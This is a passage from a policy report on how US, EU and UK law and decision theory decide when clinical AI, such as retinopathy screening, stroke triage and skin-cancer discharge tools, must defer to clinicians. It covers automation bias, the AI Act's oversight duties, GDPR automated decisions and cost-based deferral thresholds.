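For a hospital, the larger omission is workload. The FDA's test covers how urgent a decision is, but not how many decisions the clinician has to make. Its examples of exempt software describe a professional "expected to have sufficient time and training". A pharmacist with 150 routine recommendations to approve in a morning may have less time for each one than an emergency doctor has for a single alert, yet the software remains exempt. The FDA's own argument about time is therefore a good reason for deployers to track review time, even where no device rule applies.

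### The case for the 2026 changes, and against them

The case for loosening the guidance rests partly on the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts complaints, including from the current chairman of the Senate health committee, that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with arguably no basis in the law and held back useful products. The complaint about single recommendations has some force, because Congress exempted software that provides "recommendations" and did not obviously mean that there must always be several. A developer required to show more than one option could also comply by adding treatments that no sensible doctor would choose.

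*What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) reports that the FDA presented the change as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". However, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, which seems right because image analysis and urgent alerts remain under FDA oversight.

The main objection is that a doctor will probably accept a single answer with less thought than a ranked list, which at least reminds the doctor that there are alternatives. The FDA still describes automation bias in the guidance, but it cites only one source for it, a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decisions. That paper supports the FDA's caution about urgent software but is little help in deciding whether a non-urgent tool with a single recommendation is safe.

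The exemption also relies on the clinician as the safeguard, an arrangement that the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II criticises in medical AI generally. The manufacturer has to make clinician review possible, and the FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show this. But the FDA does not require anyone to measure whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations in practice. Leaving out that measurement is reasonable for a low-risk vaccination reminder, but a hospital should do some of the testing itself when a tool chooses between surgery and physiotherapy.

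### An autonomous device: retinopathy screening

Once software is a device, the deferral point depends on the intended use that the FDA authorised. Some authorised devices leave very little to the clinician. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. Muoio reports in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* that IDx-DR was the first AI diagnostic system the FDA had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation.

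Staff at a primary care clinic photograph each eye twice and send the pictures to the software. According to the FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the device is for use "to automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy" in adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It has three possible outputs, and the FDA attached an instruction to each:

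- **Detected:** refer the patient immediately to an eye care provider.
- **Not detected:** strongly encourage the patient to test again at an appropriate time.
- **Insufficient quality:** the patient should "always be immediately retested or referred to an eye care provider".

A blurred photograph can be a sign of disease. If the software gives no result after staff have widened the patient's pupils with drops, the FDA warns that the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as cataract. The clinic therefore can't treat "no result" as a failed test to repeat next year.

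Of the 892 people who completed the IDx-DR trial, 40 had reference images that the expert reading centre could not analyse, and another 33 had no usable output from the software. Among the remaining 819, IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%. The 95% confidence interval was 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could be below the trial's 85% threshold. Specificity was 89.5%.

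That sensitivity excludes the 33 people without an output. If eight of them had the disease, about the same share as in the rest of the trial, and a clinic sent all 33 home without follow-up, the clinic would have found 173 of 206 cases, a sensitivity of 84%. The pathway would have fallen below the threshold because of the missed follow-up, even though the software performed exactly as it did in the trial.

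In its summary, the FDA tells physicians to review the results and advise patients about referral. But the device is meant for clinics without eye specialists, so the doctor will usually have no second reading of the photographs to compare with the result. If the software wrongly reports "not detected", the doctor is unlikely to notice.

The authorisation also covers only one model of camera, the Topcon NW400, and the FDA warns that the software does not screen for glaucoma or any other eye disease. A clinic that uses a different camera, or screens people already diagnosed with retinopathy, is outside the authorised use. A specification can require staff or software to check each of these limits before the AI analyses the patient's images.

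The FDA placed IDx-DR in class II, its middle risk class, and set special controls that later devices of the same type must also meet. The controls include training for the people who take the photographs, tests of whether that training works, and a warning that patients must be told about follow-up care. EyeArt, a competing system that the FDA cleared in 2020, also reports when an image is "ungradable", according to Innolitics.

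### A triage device: every scan still gets read

Radiology triage software has a much smaller role. Muoio mentions an early example from Viz.AI, which the FDA authorised shortly before IDx-DR. The Viz.AI software analyses CT scans for signs of stroke and flags those that may need a clinician's attention.

The federal regulation for this type of device, 21 CFR 892.2080, describes software that helps prioritise images and notifies clinicians about urgent ones. The software does not remove cases from the reading queue, and the normal reading process remains the default for every scan. A clinician must therefore interpret each image, whether or not the software flags it.

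| | Retinopathy screening (IDx-DR) | Radiology triage |
|---|---|---|
| What the software decides | Whether the patient needs an eye specialist now | Which scans get attention first |
| Who interprets the image | No clinician, if the result is "not detected" | A clinician, for every scan |
| If the software cannot process the image | Staff retest or refer the patient | The scan stays in the normal queue |
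| If the software misses the disease | The patient goes home until the next screening | The scan waits its turn |

Triage software can harm a patient whose scan it fails to flag, because flagged scans move ahead of hers. Suppose a radiologist spends six minutes on each scan, and a woman with a stroke is third in the queue. The software misses her stroke but flags four scans behind hers, and the worklist moves all four to the front. She is now seventh and waits 24 minutes longer than she would have without the software. No clinician reviewed the new order before it took effect, so the reordering is a small autonomous decision. A hospital can limit the harm by setting a maximum wait for unflagged scans.

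The radiologist may also look less carefully at a scan that the software has not flagged. If the department is short of staff, managers may question whether unflagged scans need a full reading at all. Dropping that reading would turn a triage tool into an autonomous one, with no change to the software and none of the evidence that the FDA required for IDx-DR. Buyers should check the authorisation to see who reads the image, because sales material may describe both kinds of product only as "FDA cleared".

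### Generative AI and more autonomous systems

IDx-DR has three possible outputs, so it is fairly easy to say what the clinic must do after each one. A system built on generative AI can produce open-ended text, so it has no fixed list of outputs. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change of policy.

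The paper sorts software by what it does and by how serious the consequences of an error would be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity:

- giving information without directing anyone
- directing someone to take an action
- taking the action under a health professional's supervision
- acting fully autonomously

Risk depends on both scales together. In an example that MedTech Dive reports, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for strep throat may carry a different risk from autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

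The FDA is also considering testing devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors, first examining their abilities and then assessing them in clinical settings. The UK's National Commission had a similar idea for advanced AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten groups of abilities that the tests could cover, including whether the system defers to a clinician when it is uncertain. False confidence about disputed or outdated information would count as a safety failure, as would sending everyone to the emergency department, so a system could not pass by deferring every case. The tests would also check whether systems that carry out several steps by themselves stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

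The intended use would determine what a test measures. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA suggests that the right comparison might involve the clinician and device "working together as a human-AI team", or the device alone in an autonomous workflow. A good result for the team would be weak evidence that the software is safe without the clinician, or that the team would do as well in a hospital where clinicians have far less time than those in the study.

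The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model on one group of patients. The argument is reasonable, despite the firm's commercial interest in cheaper authorisation. But patients would bear more of the early risk, and the monitoring would depend heavily on hospitals keeping usable records.

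The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative functions are devices, or how the new levels relate to the existing risk classes, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the line between informing and directing "is not self-evident" and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the risks. The experience with "time-critical" suggests that the Chamber is right to ask for definitions early.

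Health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Some lawyers doubt whether the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA's paper does not address the agency's legal powers.

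Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, a narrow device that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive wrote after the August paper that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc's design may explain the disagreement, since Innolitics describes it as a conversational model wrapped around a fixed clinical protocol. Neither source describes a generative system that the FDA has authorised to diagnose or treat patients on its own.

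Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, but no draft on generative devices appears to be public as of early December. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. After publishing its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA developed policy through individual decisions well before it issued the main guidance. These included the first predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make agreed updates without a new application. A hospital considering a generative device in 2027 may therefore learn more about the device's deferral point from its authorisation than from any general FDA document.

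## What EU law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) addresses deferral by listing what the clinician overseeing a medical AI system must be able to do, if the Act classes that system as high-risk. These requirements will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. Until then, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) governs the product, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone.

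### When medical AI is high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions for classifying medical AI as high-risk. The AI must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must need third-party assessment by a notified body. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) applies these conditions to each type of device, following guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national experts.

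| Type of device | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|
| Class I, in most cases | No |
| Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes |
| Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes |
| Device that a hospital makes for its own use under MDR Article 5(5) | No |

The EU places most diagnostic software in class IIa or above, so the law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI-enabled devices to be high-risk. DERM is clearly high-risk because it is in class III.

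The last row matters to public hospitals because large teaching hospitals often build their own software. A hospital that trains a skin lesion model and uses it only on its own patients does not need a notified body if it meets the conditions of Article 5(5). The AI Act's oversight duties then do not apply to the model, even if it does the same job as a commercial product that must meet them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count, unless its failure would endanger health. Suppose a device contains a separate AI module that sorts deferred cases into dermatologists' inboxes. If the module misplaces a referral, a cancer may go untreated, so it would very likely count as a safety component even if the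 manufacturer described it as a time-saver.

Some hospital AI is also high-risk because its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. The list includes the triage of emergency patients, and the duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027. The Act sets no separate date for a medical device that is also on this list, so a manufacturer of emergency triage software should plan for the earlier date.

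### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, a manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It specifies almost no software features apart from a "stop" button, so the examples below illustrate what each ability could mean for a dermatologist at a workstation on the skin cancer pathway.

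The dermatologist must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. When she opens a photograph of a mole under a fingernail, the screen might show a warning that the manufacturer tested few such photographs. Monitoring also requires totals, so someone needs a weekly chart of the system's labels. If the share of "benign" labels rises from 57% to 70% after the clinic buys new cameras, the dermatologist is unlikely to notice while working through one patient at a time.

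She must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A notice at login would arguably satisfy that wording. Under a more demanding design, she would record her own impression before seeing the AI's label, or would occasionally receive a test case with a known answer. Experiments are needed to establish which of these measures work.

To interpret the output correctly, she needs to know what a score of 0.03 means. It means a 3% chance of cancer only if the manufacturer has calibrated the score that way for patients like hers. If the software colours the parts of the photograph that influenced the score, the screen should show a note that the colours don't outline a tumour.

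Article 14 also requires that the clinician be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Booking a biopsy against a "benign" label should therefore take about as little effort as accepting the label. Requiring a written justification only when she disagrees with the system discourages overrides. Reversal is harder after the discharge letter has been sent, because the clinician then has to reach the patient and persuade them to come back.

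The last ability is to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". For software that discharges patients, just switching it off may not be safe, because new referrals could sit unread in a queue. A safe halt would send them all to dermatologists. On the invented figures for this pathway, the dermatologists would have 1,000 cases to read instead of 428, so the hospital needs a plan for the extra work before anyone stops the system.

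None of these abilities determines which cases the AI must defer. Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A hospital could comply while a dermatologist reviews every photograph. It could probably also comply while the AI discharges patients by itself, as long as a competent clinician monitors the results, can recall patients and can halt the system.

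The same article contains a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU legislators did not write a similar rule for a cancer discharge, so the deferral rule has to come from the manufacturer's instructions, national law or the hospital itself.

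### How the manufacturer and the hospital divide the work

Article 14 allows two kinds of oversight measure. The manufacturer can build a measure into the product, such as a lock on the discharge letter, or specify one for the hospital to carry out, such as a second read of every "benign" label.

Article 26 of the AI Act covers the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer. The hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions require a second read before discharge, a hospital that skips it will be breaking the Act and using the device outside its intended purpose. But the hospital remains free to organise its own staff, and the Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

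Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. The Act mentions the bias only in the manufacturer's duties, yet the over-reliance happens in the hospital. Psychologists have linked the bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and the way software presents information. The manufacturer controls the interface and instructions, while the hospital controls most of the other factors.

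They also object that the Act calls for awareness of automation bias rather than a reduction in it. A manufacturer may conclude that a warning in the manual is enough, but a dermatologist who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong label at the end of a long list. Sharing the list among more dermatologists might help her without making her any more aware of the bias. The Act also gives little attention to product design, because a product's tendency to encourage over-reliance does not affect whether it is classed as high-risk.

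Their remedy relies partly on interpreting the Act. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, they would judge a manufacturer's measures by whether those measures work. They would also read Article 26 as obliging the hospital to address the causes it controls. They want the technical standards that will support the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the expected measures change with the evidence.

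The criticism seems right on its main point, that the hospital's duty is too vague to prevent an unrealistic workload. The Act does require oversight measures to suit the context of use, and the "support" that a hospital owes its overseers could include enough time to review each case. A manufacturer could also specify a maximum number of cases per hour, but the Act does not require this, and a limit would make its product look worse than a rival's without one.

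Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that under a stricter duty, manufacturers might protect themselves by making software flag almost every result as uncertain. Clinicians would then reject correct advice too often. On the skin pathway, more patients would have biopsies of harmless moles.

Enforcement is also difficult. A breach can lead to a substantial fine, but one wrongly accepted label does not prove automation bias, because the dermatologist may have studied the photograph and made the same mistake as the software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps on a series of decisions. Such a case would depend heavily on the logs that the Act separately requires.

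### When these duties start

The AI Act entered into force in 2024, but its duties start in stages. The duties for high-risk medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will supervise and assess the systems.

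| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already gives equivalent protection |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in medical devices, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

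Much existing guidance still gives the old date, 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (June 2025), the official guidance on how the AI Act and device law fit together, uses that date. OpenRegulatory repeated it in its August 2026 summary, after the law had changed. The correct date for both documents is now 2 August 2028, including in the passages on devices already on the market.

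A manufacturer that sells at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. In 2032, a private clinic could therefore still buy an unchanged 2027 model with none of the oversight features that Article 14 requires.

Public hospitals may be better protected, because manufacturers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The Act does not define "public authority", so it may be unclear whether a particular hospital counts, especially if it is a state-owned company. A hospital buying a system before 2028 can avoid this uncertainty by writing the Article 14 abilities into the contract.

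In its 2027 decision on duplicate duties, the Commission can limit Article 14 for medical devices if device law provides equivalent protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It can't use this power to limit the hospital's duties under Article 26, because the power doesn't cover that article.

One duty in the AI Act already applies to hospitals. Article 4 originally required manufacturers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes this change as a softening. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 adds that nobody has to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. A hospital can probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if a dermatologist who reviews AI results learns little from it.

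### What device law requires until then

The MDR requires manufacturers to deal with some of the causes of automation bias, though it does not mention automation bias itself. They must put safe design before warnings, as the MHRA also expects. They must also reduce the risk of use error, taking into account users' knowledge and training and the environment in which they will use the device.

These rules partly address the complaint that EU law ignores context. A manufacturer that expects dermatologists to review photographs in a busy clinic should design and test its device for that setting. If the manufacturer assumes in its risk file that dermatologists will catch the AI's misses, a notified body can ask for evidence that they do so under those conditions. However, the MDR does not specify how much evidence is enough, and the hospital may later give its dermatologists far less time than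 the manufacturer assumed.

The manufacturer also needs clinical evidence that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. Once the device is on the market, the manufacturer must collect information about its performance and report serious incidents. These requirements depend on the device's declared purpose, so a manufacturer that claims its software can discharge patients on its own needs evidence for that use.

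OpenRegulatory advises manufacturers to add the AI Act's requirements to the quality system and technical files they already keep for the MDR. The notified body will then assess both together. OpenRegulatory also recommends that manufacturers document who can monitor, ignore, override or stop the output, and how they control automation bias, because a stop button alone is not an oversight strategy. Hospitals could ask for this documentation now, before the Act requires it.

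### The proposal to make device law the main framework

The device industry would prefer a single set of requirements. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, so the law for that type of product has to supply the AI requirements.

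MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, argues that putting the AI requirements into device law would avoid overlapping obligations and keep safety standards high. Its wider complaint about cost has some support. An official evaluation found that the existing device rules had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A second set of AI duties could add to those delays if notified bodies are short of qualified staff.

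Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, sees less at stake, because one combined assessment is planned in any case and developers would face the same requirements in either section, directly under the AI Act or through device law. If so, the move would save the industry less than it hopes, and patients would lose less than critics might fear. But this depends on device law faithfully adopting the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says the proposal would require the Commission to take those requirements into account when it makes further rules under the MDR, which is weaker than a duty to reproduce them.

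Team-NB's reassurance also covers only developers. Article 26, which requires hospitals to assign competent people to oversight, is not among the few articles that apply to Section B products. The EU has already moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission must carry a list of AI Act requirements over into machinery law that includes Article 14 but not Article 26. If medical devices were moved on the same terms, manufacturers would still have to design for oversight, but hospitals would no longer have a duty under the AI Act to staff it properly. This is a strong reason to oppose the move, or at least to write an equivalent duty for hospitals into device law.

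An earlier attempt to make this move failed. Medical Device Network reported that Parliament voted for it on 26 March 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, and quoted a commentator who welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition". The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep parallel requirements, and its position prevailed in the agreement of 7 May.

Lawyers disagree about whether that settled the matter. Gleiss Lutz concluded that there would be no exemption, while Taylor Wessing expects the question to be decided mainly in the device reform. Taylor Wessing's reading seems safer, because the reform is a separate bill. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the list in Annex I. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported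 on 25 November that Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026. The Council must also approve it, because the two institutions decide on an equal footing (European Parliament, 2025). Medical devices remain in Section A for now.

### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR already applies, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. To base such a decision on health data, the hospital also needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. The UK articles that replaced Article 22 set a similar condition.

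A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU made it much less safe for a hospital to assume that Article 22 does not apply if a dermatologist signs every discharge. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

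The Court was concerned that people would otherwise lack legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that the Court looked at the whole process, not only at who was formally responsible. A score can therefore count as the decision even if a person had full authority to depart from it.

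Suppose a dermatologist receives a photograph with a score of 0.03 and the label "benign". She opens the photograph, considers the patient's history and decides that discharge is safe. She has probably made the decision herself, with the score as one input. If her clinic instead discharges everyone who scores below 0.05, and she signs the letters in batches without opening the photographs, the score has determined the outcome. A patient discharged this way would have a good argument that the clinic had made an automated decision about them.

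Most cases will lie between these two, and the Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't by itself establish whether reliance is strong. It would be more informative to know what the dermatologist looked at besides the score, how long she had, and what happened when her own impression differed from it.

Applying the judgment to hospitals also calls for caution, because it concerned a score that one company passed to another, which used it to decide whether to enter into a contract. A hospital usually runs the AI on its own patients, and discharging a patient differs from refusing a loan. But it would be odd if patients had less protection because the same organisation produced the score and signed off the decision. Responsibility is fairly clear when a hospital runs the AI itself, because the hospital, rather than the software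 manufacturer, generally controls the data processing.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act does not rule out an automated decision under the GDPR. The AI Act requires that the overseer be able to disregard the output and have suitable training and support. Under SCHUFA, the test is how far the outcome actually depended on the score. A hospital could buy well-designed software, train its dermatologists properly and still breach Article 22 if they later stop looking at the photographs. If the hospital relies on one of the exceptions, the patient can generally still ask for human intervention and contest the decision, as in the UK.

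The Commission's wider package of digital reforms, published in November 2025, would amend the GDPR, including the wording of Article 22. Member states agreed their position on the data protection part on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a final text, so hospitals should keep following the existing article and the SCHUFA judgment.

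## Choosing the rule that decides when the AI defers

UK, US and EU law largely leave the numerical threshold for deferral to the manufacturer and the hospital. The standard way to choose one comes from C. K. Chow, a pattern recognition researcher. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, he worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character and leave it to a person instead of guessing. Declining to answer in this way is now called the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to reject when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from rejecting.

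### Weighing a miss against a review

Suppose the AI on the skin cancer pathway can either discharge a patient or defer her case, and that her probability of having cancer is p. A miss costs M and a dermatologist's review costs R, in the same units. If the AI discharges her, the expected cost is pM. If it defers to a dermatologist who never makes a mistake, the cost is R. The AI should therefore defer when pM is greater than R:

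defer when p > R ÷ M

If a miss is 500 times as costly as a review, the threshold is 1 ÷ 500, or 0.2%.

The figure of 500 is a value judgement. M has to include the harm of a late diagnosis, and R the dermatologist's time and whatever else she could have done with it. People will disagree about both, but any threshold implies a ratio between them, so a threshold can be checked by working out its ratio. The invented rule for the woman with the mole deferred cases that scored 0.05 or above. If the score is a true probability, that rule implies that a missed cancer is only 20 times as bad as a few minutes spent looking at a photograph. Few dermatologists would accept that ratio. A threshold of 0.002 would have sent the woman's photograph, which scored 0.03, to a dermatologist.

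Chow's original rule treats all errors as equally bad, which suits recognising printed characters better than diagnosing patients. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule in which the machine rejects a case when the probability of its most likely answer is no higher than 1 − c, where c is the cost of rejecting as a fraction of the cost of an error. If c is 0.1, the machine answers whenever that probability is above 90%. On the skin pathway, it would discharge a patient with a 5% risk of cancer, because "benign" is 95% likely. A supplier that says its system "defers when uncertain" may mean a rule of this kind, so a buyer should ask what risk of disease the rule allows in the patients it sends home.

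### When the reviewer can be wrong

Dermatologists also miss cancers. Suppose the reviewer has sensitivity s, so she finds a share s of the cancers she reviews. Deferring then costs R for the review plus p(1 − s)M for the cancers she misses. Discharging still costs pM. Deferral is better when pM > R + p(1 − s)M, which simplifies to:

defer when p > R ÷ (sM)

M is still 500R in the table, which also shows the expected cost of reviewing a patient whose risk is 0.3%. Discharging the same patient without review has an expected cost of 1.5R.

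| Reviewer's sensitivity | Defer above this risk | Cost of reviewing a patient at 0.3% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20% | 1.00R |
| 90% | 0.22% | 1.15R |
| 50% | 0.40% | 1.75R |

The formula defers fewer patients as the reviewing gets worse. If tired dermatologists find only half of the cancers, the patient at 0.3% risk goes home without a review. The arithmetic is correct, because a poor review costs the same as a good one and finds fewer cancers. But a hospital that followed the formula mechanically would respond to bad reviewing by letting the AI decide more cases, and would save money by doing so.

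The formula treats the review's sensitivity, s, as fixed, but the hospital can change it. If restoring sensitivity to 90% made the review 30% more expensive, the review would cost 1.3R and the remaining misses 0.15R. The total of 1.45R would still be less than the 1.5R for discharging the patient. A sensible specification therefore sets a minimum for s. If measured sensitivity falls below it, the service improves the review and leaves the threshold unchanged.

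The relevant sensitivity, s, is also hard to measure. A dermatologist may find 95% of all cancers but far fewer of those that the AI scores low, because these tend to look harmless and the AI has already given them a reassuring label. The invented figures for this pathway include only two such cancers per 1,000 patients, so a small audit can't estimate s.

Reviewers raise false alarms too, which the formula above omits. Suppose the dermatologist sends 20% of healthy patients for a biopsy, and each unnecessary biopsy costs 20R. With 90% sensitivity, the threshold rises from 0.22% to about 1.1%. Because one easily overlooked cost can raise the threshold fivefold, whoever sets it should list every cost and show how the threshold changes with each.

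### When there are more deferrals than clinicians can review

Suppose GPs refer 10,000 patients a year to the pathway. The rule sends 7,000 of them to dermatologists, who have time for 6,000.

The service can raise the threshold until only 6,000 cases exceed it, so the AI decides 1,000 more. If the average risk in those 1,000 cases is 0.5%, about five more patients with cancer go home without a review.

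If the service keeps the threshold, the backlog grows by 1,000 cases a year, or two months' work. If dermatologists read cases in order of arrival, a patient referred at the end of the first year waits two months, and one referred a year later waits four. At 5% prevalence, 500 of the year's patients have cancer, and nearly all of them join that queue. A two-month delay for many people with melanoma could easily do more harm than five missed cancers, some of which a GP would refer again. Delay matters less for a slow-growing skin cancer, so keeping the threshold and accepting the queue may be the better choice in that case.

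Reading the highest-risk cases first protects most of the patients with cancer. But while referrals exceed capacity, the dermatologists may never reach the patients at the back of the queue. Those patients are arguably worse off than the ones the AI discharges, who at least have a letter telling them to come back if the mole changes.

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) analysed how to divide cases among human and AI readers when each can take only a fixed share. They proved that the best policy subtracts a constant from each reader's expected accuracy on a case and picks the reader with the highest result. The constant is a "shadow price" that accounts for the use of scarce capacity. Subtracting it is equivalent to increasing R in the cost formula, so limited capacity calls for a higher threshold but the same kind of rule.

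The shadow price also shows what another review would be worth. If the 1,000 patients have risks spread evenly between 0.2% and 0.8%, the new threshold is 0.8%, as if each review cost 4R. One extra review at that threshold would prevent harm worth four times its cost. Reviewing the whole group would cost 1,000R and, with a perfect reviewer, prevent five misses worth 2,500R. On these numbers, the hospital should pay for extra clinics before it raises the threshold.

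Wu and colleagues also tested software that learns which reader suits which case. One test used Camelyon17, a set of pathology images from several hospitals. Two simple classifiers, each trained at a different hospital, acted as the readers for images from a third. Matching cases to readers beat random assignment at every division of the work tested. With an even split, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for a benchmark that was given the readers' strengths in advance and had no capacity limit. No clinician took part in this test, and the software was given the right answer immediately after each case. A service that discharges patients may not hear of a missed cancer for months, if at all. The analysis also leaves out the harm from waiting.

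### Calibration, and why a threshold stops working

These thresholds all rely on the AI's score being a probability. Scores are calibrated if 3% of the patients who score 3% have cancer, and the same holds for every other score. A system can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If a fault halved every score, the ranking would stay the same, but a patient whose true risk was 0.3% would score 0.15%, fall below a threshold of 0.2% and go home.

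Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. In practice they usually aren't. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) makes this point and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimated probabilities were far off. The estimates are hardest to check at the low risks where the AI is supposed to act alone. To be 95% confident that a group's risk is below 0.2%, a service would need to follow up about 1,500 patients in that group and find no cancers.

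A change in prevalence breaks calibration even if the software and the disease stay the same. Suppose the manufacturer calibrated the score in a clinic where 5% of patients have cancer, and a hospital uses it where 20% do. The odds of cancer before the test are 4.75 times as high at the hospital, so the odds at every score rise by the same factor. A patient who scores 0.2% now has a risk of about 0.94%, so under the same rule the AI would discharge patients at nearly five times the intended risk. The hospital can correct for this if it knows its own prevalence and if cancers look alike in both places.

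New equipment can make a deferral system fail in ways that no such correction can fix. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared seven ways of building a deferral system for glaucoma, using 101,442 photographs of the retina. When tested on photographs from a different camera, none of the seven systems classified the images well enough to make deferral worth measuring. A hospital that buys new cameras should send every case to clinicians until it has tested the system on the new images.

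### Learning where clinicians do better

A risk threshold ignores how much a human review would improve on the AI's judgment, which can vary from case to case. A dermatologist, for example, may be much better than the AI at judging moles under fingernails but no better at judging ordinary ones. Methods known as learning to defer try to exploit such differences. Madras and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave it a firmer theoretical basis.

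Mozannar and Sontag's method trains a classifier, which makes the diagnosis, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert decides the case. Each training example needs the image, the correct diagnosis and the expert's answer. The system makes an error if the rejector keeps a case that the classifier gets wrong, or defers a case that the expert gets wrong. Ordinary training methods can't minimise a raw count of these errors, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smoother quantity that, with enough data, leads to the same best rule.

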